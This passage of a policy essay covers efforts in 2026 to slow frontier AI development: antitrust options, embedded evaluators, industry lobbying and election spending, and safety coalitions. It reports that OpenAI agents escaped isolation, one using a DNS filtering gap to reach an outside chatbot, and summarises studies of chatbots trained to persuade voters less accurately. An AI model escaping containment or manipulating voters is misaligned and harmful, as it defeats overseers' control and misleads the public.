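An analysis of antitrust policy in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reduce this risk by issuing guidance that promises to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This would cost little and require no vote in Congress. However, guidance only describes how the agencies intend to act, so a subscriber or a state attorney general could still sue.

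Congress could pass an exemption to protect companies that slow down together from antitrust suits. Lawfare suggests the existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats as a model. A similar law for pacing might let companies agree to all stop training if a model fails a certain test. Joining would be voluntary, so Zuckerberg could refuse, and the companies that signed would still need to know whether the others were complying.

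*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is understandable, since executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, or agree on standards that smaller rivals can't afford. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, which also weakens the case for one. Much safety work can indeed go ahead without an exemption, but a joint limit on the speed of development probably can't. An exemption that covered only specific safety measures, with officials present at the talks, would answer much of the objection.

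A law that limited the pace of every company would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a pause after a model shows dangerous capabilities: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests all their models, and a law requiring developers to test and pause. The options with more power to hold a reluctant company to a pause also need more help from the state. By December 2026, the companies had reached only the first of these options.

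### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can help with the assurance problem even if companies have not agreed on speed. Amodei proposes giving them offices, access badges and company laptops, and letting them inspect how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. They would also report incidents and help assess whether the models are aligned. He names METR as an example of such an evaluator.

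Evaluators of this kind could notice some things that a pre-release test would miss, such as a company using a dangerous model internally or quietly restarting a training run. If they could publicly confirm that a company had slowed down, its rivals would have more reason to do the same. They would need to be free to publish their findings, because an evaluator who reports only to the company's management does nothing to reassure its competitors. But an evaluator who passes a company's training plans to its rivals could create an antitrust problem.

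By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This was a change from September, when the president dismissed the warnings. However, the recommendation does not oblige any company to let evaluators in.

The evaluators have less power than the government supervisors inside large banks, to whom Amodei compares them. Bank supervisors can legally require a bank to change what it does. AI evaluators work at the company's invitation, which it can presumably withdraw. A few weeks after Altman had promised access, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over information shared with an outside group, which suggests how easily such arrangements can cause conflict over what outsiders may know.

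Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. The promise of access for evaluators offers some support for this idea, because Altman matched it within hours. But giving access is a smaller sacrifice than a long delay, which a rival might not copy.

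### Pauses and delays by December 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its own systems escaped from isolation. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to stop training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) confirmed that the pause covered some of its training. OpenAI also said that month that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

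The next escape came on 20 September, eight days after Altman endorsed pacing. An agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside its test environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI's security improvements after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

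*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, gives details from OpenAI's own account. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as any internal use that let them operate tools. It decided to abandon the training run and start a new one with more alignment measures, although the old run already penalised escapes of this kind. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal. OpenAI said it might pause again.

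These pauses were real restraint, since OpenAI gave up training time and discarded work, but they are little evidence of whether competitors can slow down together. A company whose own agents are attacking other people's computers has an obvious reason to stop, whatever its rivals do, because it would bear much of the blame and legal liability for the next attack. Restraint is harder when every company adds to a danger and none would have to answer for it alone.

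Anthropic's delay is a better test, because no accident forced it. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model in November. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights (the files that contain a trained model). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Its existing products were unaffected.

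Anthropic adopted a second limit at the same time. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could lengthen over time. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of that time. The difference roughly indicates how much competition discourages it from waiting longer, though companies sometimes ask legislators for more than they expect to get.

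Whether these limits are large depends on what they are compared with. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 would have been fairer. He imagines that AI might need only six more generations to reach extreme capability once it starts improving itself, so 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total. Both men could be right, since a delay can be expensive for a company and still give safety researchers very little time.

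The pace of releases did not visibly slow that autumn, although the industry had agreed to slow down. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, an update to the line it had slowed in August. These releases do not prove that the pauses had no effect, because a company can improve and sell a model it has already trained while it delays the next one. The effect of a pause in September or a delay in November would mostly appear in 2027.

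Some companies have also done more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI took steps that outsiders can describe and date. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea, but neither announced a delay or a pause, or promised access, in his message on 12 September.

### Alarm, advantage or favourable rules

Critics doubted the companies' motives from the first day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company has less to fear from a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk's support is also less surprising given that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

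Commercial interest explains some of this well, particularly the preference for rules that bind rivals. It explains less well why OpenAI, which was behind, agreed with its competitor, postponed its own listing and discarded a training run. Anthropic's delay also used up some of the lead it was supposedly trying to protect. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not mind, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

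Sacks suggested another selfish motive, writing that the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. This may well be part of the explanation, especially for OpenAI's pauses. But if fear of being sued makes companies more careful, liability law is achieving some of what advocates of restraint want, and it can do so even when a company doesn't care about anyone's safety.

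There is more evidence for the charge that the call was a bid for favourable rules. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, renewed the company's call for a law that could block unsafe models. The industry also had reason to fear harsher rules. Legislators were pressing for action less than two months before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought a public commitment to safety might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they had not chosen. A moderate law they had helped to write would suit them better than a ban.

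However, this reading became somewhat weaker over the autumn by Sacks's own standard, which was that the companies would show they were insincere if they waited for the government. OpenAI paused again within two weeks, and Anthropic later delayed a model although no law or agreement was in place. Sincere alarm probably explains part of what they did, because the employees and executives closest to the technology had been giving similar warnings in June and July, before the election campaign reached its height.

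The motives are hard to separate because so far they have mostly led to the same decisions. Anthropic was far enough ahead to delay for six weeks, and OpenAI had to repair its defences anyway. Holding back a model while a rival overtook it would be much stronger evidence of a company's sincerity, but Amodei has not promised to do that. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

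## Industry money, lobbying and the 2026 US elections

AI developers that don't want to slow down can try to prevent laws that would force them to. They and their investors have plenty of money for this, and will have more if their products keep improving. Some well-known theories of politics predict that they will usually win. If so, the third premise, that those who want restraint can prevail, would be false. The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a partial test of this prediction, because both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on them.

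### Why business might win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a law would cost five AI companies $10 billion in total and benefit 300 million people by $30 billion in total. Each company would lose $2 billion, so any one of them could sensibly spend $100 million on a campaign with a one-in-ten chance of stopping the law, even if the other four paid nothing. Each member of the public would gain $100. Few people would spend months on politics for that, especially as they would get the same $100 if others did the work. The law could easily fail even though its benefits are three times its costs.

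By this argument, the industry's advantage grows with its wealth. If the law threatened $100 billion of profits, each company could justify spending ten times as much. But the same reasoning applies to a company that wants the law, either because it fears the technology or because the law would hurt its rivals more than it would hurt the company. Such a company can pay for the public's side of the campaign as long as its interests match the public's.

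Firms also have power that does not depend on lobbying. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, pointed out in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments need growth and jobs to stay in office, while private firms decide where to invest. Officials who think a law would drive investment away may drop it without being lobbied. This structural power should increase as more of a country's growth comes from AI, but it is weaker when the threat to investment isn't credible. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reports that analysts expected capital spending on AI to stay strong in 2027 although the new Congress was likely to be more hostile. That could reassure officials who want to regulate, though the analysts may have expected no strong law to pass.

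Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry's efforts lead its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. This can happen without bribery, because officials who regulate a technical subject need information that often only the companies have. As frontier models become more expensive and complicated, fewer outsiders can check what developers tell officials. Capture can also produce rules that are too strict for small competitors, and David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking such rules.

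If AI becomes more prominent as it becomes more dangerous, the companies could lose political power even as they grow richer, contrary to what all these arguments suggest. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of takeover rules in Europe and Japan, found that business usually gets its way on issues the public ignores, because politicians defer to managers' expertise, but loses much of this advantage once an issue becomes prominent.

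### Lobbying and comments to regulators

Lobbying mostly happens when the public is paying little attention, which favours business. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which has many interests in Washington besides AI, spent about $24 million. These figures exclude other forms of influence, such as grants to researchers and informal advice to officials. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed opinions about which methods companies use, but they do not establish how well the methods work.

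In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for capture in the publicly available comments that people send to US federal agencies. Anyone may comment when an agency proposes a rule or asks for advice, and the agency must consider the comments before it makes a proposed rule final. The study covered 40 consultations on AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. Of the 13,698 comments, 2,664 remained after the team removed very short ones, mass campaigns and supplementary files. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

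Businesses' comments contained less technical evidence than other people's, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with it. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies all cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Businesses were not significantly more likely than others to cite their own work, but when they did, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed. Just 38 of the 779 commenters, spanning several kinds of organisation, made 55% of all self-citations.

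These results count against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with documents. They are much weaker evidence against capture in general, because Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies did what businesses asked. They cite earlier research which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Comments may therefore matter less than other channels. A company that can meet officials or testify to Congress has less need to cite sources in its comments, and trade associations may do that work for it. Tran and colleagues found that these associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did.

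### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, used a huge fund to oppose candidates who favoured strict rules and reward friendly candidates in both parties. AI donors copied this approach, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

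Leading the Future began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). It supports Democrats through its committee Think Big and Republicans through its committee American Mission. By June 2026 it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million (KERA News, 2026).

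Public First started a few months later to oppose it, also with a committee for each party. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go towards elections, though such a gift may free other donors' money for campaigns. The two networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. Both accept some safeguards, such as protection for children. They disagree most about preemption, which Public First Action opposes unless adequate federal safeguards come with it.

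These disclosures may be incomplete. The Intercept found that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the $250 million figure reported in the news also includes $170 million spent by the crypto industry. Crypto suffered the year's biggest defeat when Sherrod Brown of Ohio won a Senate seat despite the $64 million it spent to stop him.

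### The New York primary

The two AI networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the election cycle. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending.

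Bores lost, but it is unclear how much of a victory this was for the industry. Its side had spent less, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future did not celebrate in its public response. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has a motive to believe this, but a Republican in Utah had some success with the same issue that month. Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate.

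### The results in November

Leading the Future became much more cautious after June. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. Its final total was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future was also losing donors, according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026). Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

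On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). The table covers seven competitive races in which at least one of the two networks spent money, in the primary or later. Its figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

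| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Graham (R), $4.8 million, including money from an allied cause | None | Andrews (D), 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Montana, 1st district | Flint (R), $590,000 | None | Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Buckhout (R), $509,000, in the primary | None | Davis (D), about 50.1% to 46.8% |
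| Florida, 25th district | Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz (D), 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Alabama, 2nd district | None | Marques (R), $960,000, in the primary | Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th district | None | Against Evans (R), $600,000 | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None | Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts (R), 50.3% to 43.7% |

The AI industry put more money into South Carolina than into any other competitive general election. American Mission supported the Republican, Darline Graham, as did Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, criticised her over the money and called her "Data Center Darline".

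The table only partly supports Public First's description of the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future's side won one of its four races and Public First's won two of its four, a small difference. Democrats won six of the seven races, and the exception was Nebraska, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Both networks lost wherever they supported a Republican against a Democrat, including in Florida, Alabama and the Carolinas. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result much better than which AI network was on the candidate's side. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on Republicans in four Senate races, and all four lost.

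The combined figures for AI and crypto can also mislead, because one Ohio race dominates the losses. By the morning after the election, AI and crypto money had been on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. That money totaled $74.7 million in the losing races and $28.3 million in the winning ones. Ohio accounts for about $64 million of the losses, and without it the losing total falls to about $11 million, well below the winning total.

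Safe seats distort the figures in the opposite direction, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake claimed to have supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### Whether voters rejected the industry

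Several writers saw the election as a revolt against AI. Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, writes in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that the Democrats have a mandate to rein in frontier labs. He notes that Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and that Brown called his opponent in Ohio "the face of data centers". *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two campaigners, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in their choice for Congress.

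Technology industry insiders, however, were convinced that voters had not repudiated Big Tech or data centres, Landymore (2026) reports in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*. He clearly thinks they are deceiving themselves, but they have a reasonable case. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the exit polls Newton himself describes found voters angry about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Voters can honestly call data centres a key issue when asked about them and still care more about the price of petrol.

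Both readings could be true of different races. Andrews and Brown mentioned data centres in their victory speeches (collected in Hendrix (2026), *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*), so they evidently thought the issue had helped them. But they complained about who decides what companies may build, which is different from demanding restraints on dangerous models. A fair test of the money's effect would compare Republicans who received AI money with Republicans in similar places who did not. If the first group lost more support, the money probably hurt them. Seven races in a year with a strong national swing are too few to tell.

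### What the money may have bought anyway

Super PACs can gain influence without winning close races. In June, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior congressman such as Bores would have had little effect on AI law. She thought the groups mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates considering whether to support stricter rules. Money for a safe incumbent can serve a similar purpose, because it rewards loyalty in someone who will be voting on AI for years. If this works, election results can't measure the effect, because it will consist of bills that nobody introduces and amendments that legislators quietly drop.

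This deference depends on fear, though, and the elections probably reduced that fear. Before them, Leading the Future had a reputation as a "death star" for candidates who opposed the industry. A legislator who watched Andrews win may now worry as much about AI money being spent for them as against them. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and a few of its donors could easily replace everything it spent.

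Primaries may also be a better investment than general elections. In an election-night count (White, *Election results*), 72% of the AI and crypto money spent on primaries for seats then on the ballot had gone to the winning side. This is partly because the groups choose likely winners, and Public First's loss with Bores is a large exception. But fewer people vote in primaries, and the candidates belong to the same party, so an advertisement is more likely to make a difference. It need not mention the donor's real interest. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement praising a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, and Gober won the nomination. Most House districts are safe for one party, so the primary often decides who will represent them. The same may be true of state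 elections, where super PACs on both sides have also been active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

The election results hurt the industry's chances of preempting state AI laws more than its chances of preventing new federal restrictions. President Trump can veto any bill, and his opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. But preemption would be most secure as an act of Congress, and the Democratic majorities make one harder to pass on the industry's terms. For now, companies still have to obey state laws that Leading the Future wanted to preempt.

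### AI as a political persuader

AI companies may eventually be able to influence voters through their chatbots, a more direct method than buying advertisements. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in conversations with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than researchers have usually found for campaign advertisements. A chatbot supporting Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

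Developers can also deliberately make a model more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

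Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, but a real campaign would first have to get voters to start one. Any group that managed this could use the same tools, including groups that want to restrain AI, though those groups would probably be renting the model from one of the companies they hoped to regulate.

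## Allies, coalitions and backlash

Groups that want to restrain frontier AI usually have less money than the companies building it, so they need allies. Many people were angry with AI companies in 2026, including parents, church leaders, trade unions, actors and residents near planned data centres, but relatively few were angry mainly about the danger of frontier models. The third premise, that those who want restraint can prevail, depends partly on whether they can turn this anger into support for limits on those models.

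In a coalition, separate groups coordinate to win something they all want, while each keeps its own aims. A movement is looser and usually larger. Its supporters act for a cause over a long period, often without belonging to any organisation. In an alliance of convenience, groups want the same decision for unrelated reasons and have little to keep them together afterwards.

### Why unlike groups cooperate

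The economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of convenience in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the legal shops had to close. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality, and the two groups never had to meet.

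Environmentalists and DuPont formed a similar alliance behind the ozone treaty. David Sacks in effect accuses Anthropic of being a bootlegger. Yandle's story is also a warning about such allies, because the bootleggers wanted the shops to close but would have lost their living if people had stopped drinking. An AI company might likewise support expensive tests that its smaller rivals can't afford, then resist a limit on how fast it develops AI.

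The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier first published in 1988, describes policy as a contest between coalitions that can include legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and campaigners. A coalition can last ten years or more if its members agree on how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should have authority over it. They will compromise on details, such as the size of a fine, but rarely on those shared beliefs. Sabatier thought major policy changes usually needed an outside shock, such as an election or a disaster.

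A researcher who fears losing control of AI and a mother whose child was harmed by a chatbot could belong to the same coalition in Sabatier's sense, because both may believe that companies should not decide alone which products are safe. A farmer worried about how much water a planned data centre will use might support them only until the developer abandons the project.

### Breadth and force

Each new ally brings votes or respectability, but may also limit what the coalition can ask for. Suppose a group of researchers would support any restraint up to a halt in development, a company anything up to letting the government block releases, and a parents' group anything up to outside testing. Together they can demand at most outside testing. If a union that supports only disclosure joins, the coalition can demand only disclosure, the weakest restraint.

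The larger coalition may still be worth forming, even if it wins a weaker measure. If the original coalition had a 20% chance of winning compulsory testing and the larger one had a 60% chance of winning disclosure, testing would have to reduce the danger more than three times as much as disclosure for the original coalition to be the better choice.

Coalition members can get round this problem by supporting each other's demands as a package, although a longer list gives more people something to oppose. Stopping a law is also easier than passing one, because members can oppose a bill for different reasons but must agree on a text to pass it. Broad coalitions should therefore be better at defending existing rules than at winning new ones.

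### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broadest coalition of 2026 used the package approach. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, brought dozens of groups together to write a set of principles, which they ratified in New Orleans. Hardin (2026) announced the principles on 4 March in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also endorsed them. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

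Some of its 33 principles would severely restrain frontier development. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They also want independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control. Other principles concern labels on AI-generated content, chatbots that exploit children, and criminal penalties for some executives.

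Signing the principles did not commit anyone to campaign for the ban on superintelligence. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, supported their "spirit" and added a statement listing eight priorities, which included collective bargaining, copyright and worker training but not superintelligence. A legislator could please much of this coalition with a labelling law and better protection for children.

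In the organisers' poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, nearly as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. This gives the organisers some reason to hope for more. But supporting a prohibition in a poll is much easier than basing a vote on it, and no government had adopted such a prohibition by December.

### The conservative letter

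In May 2026, Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement, made a narrower request in a letter to President Trump, calling for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release. Mills reported that more than 60 of the president's allies had signed, including Bannon and the activist Amy Kremer. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The request specifically targeted frontier AI and would have reached the third step of the ladder. The president's party also needed the signers' supporters in November.

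The order Trump signed on 2 June gave safety-minded actors little power to restrain frontier AI. It allows the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Decoder notes that the final order explicitly rules out mandatory approval.

News Times (2026) attributes the administration's new interest in testing to Anthropic, which had shown officials what Mythos Preview could do. The evidence for the letter's influence is weaker. The government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order because of a specific security concern. The letter may have made that decision less risky politically, since the president could expect some of his own supporters to approve, but nothing suggests that the letter caused the block.

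### Encode and the defence of state laws

Encode has achieved more. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15 as a network of student volunteers, who struggled to get laws passed. She then looked for groups that already had something at stake. Encode's allies came to include mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, conservative family groups, actors and singers worried about voice cloning, and AI safety researchers.

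Together they helped pass California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Encode also co-sponsored SB 1047, the stronger California bill that the governor vetoed before SB 53. Revanur thinks the failed bill made SB 53 possible, because it introduced legislators to the subject and led the governor to ask a group of experts for recommendations.

These laws apply to frontier developers, but so far they mostly require disclosure. Revanur accepts that many companies were already publishing safety plans. She thinks the laws matter more because they build expertise in state governments, which could act quickly if Congress did not. This is plausible, and Illinois has already gone further than California by requiring outside audits. However, a state that can inspect documents does not necessarily have the power or political will to stop a model.

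The same broad alliance has been most effective at defending state laws. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Leicht attributes the vote to public opposition, which Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped turn into pressure on the Senate.

The alliance faced a harder choice in mid-2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's testing centre. In exchange, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings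 but did not discuss the bill's effect on frontier safety.

Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the safety groups had limited their own ability to bargain. Their alliance was broad enough to stop preemption, but most of their partners, such as unions and child-safety campaigners, would never give up state laws in return for the narrow rules on frontier models that safety advocates wanted.

Leicht liked the draft, but concedes it was probably never going to pass. Waiting also made sense for the safety groups, because they expected a better offer as public concern grew. The Democratic victories in November have since strengthened their position. But waiting could still be a mistake if dangerous capabilities arrive before a better offer does.

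### Street protest and violence

Protesters have asked for much stronger restraint than Encode has, but with far fewer supporters. In February 2026 PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt frontier development, held its largest protest so far, which drew about 300 people in London. The next month, the group Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts that crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

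One demand of the protesters in San Francisco was that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did. Six months later, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman supported a slower pace, also on the understanding that others would join them. Nothing suggests that the protesters persuaded either man.

A trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, may help explain the small crowds. Its researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. This may be because people see nothing they can do about extinction, even if they consider it the worst outcome.

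Even a small group can affect policy. Researchers call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says a radical flank can raise an issue's profile, or can taint everyone associated with it, particularly if it turns violent. Her organisation found that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy.

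AI protest groups have already had to deal with violence. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat by an activist linked to the group Stop AI. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document listing AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

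Within two days, police had also arrested two people over shots fired at the house. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Many social-media users with no evident tie to the safety movement celebrated the petrol bomb, while people who worked on AI safety quickly condemned it.

Public calls for restraint continued after the attack. Five weeks later, Trump's allies signed their letter calling for mandatory approval, and by September Altman himself had endorsed a slower pace. But Bannon and Altman were already well established in public life, and PauseAI was not. A small protest group could have lost recruits, donors or meetings with officials without outsiders noticing. Organisations can be quick to distance themselves from anything that sounds violent. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him,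 when clips emerged of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later expressed regret and said he had meant shutting them down.

Warnings of extinction might persuade an unstable person that violence is justified. But Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism did not bring a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. One attack is too little evidence to show which effect is larger, but it gives campaigners a good reason to reject violence before an incident as well as after one.

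### Opposition to data centres

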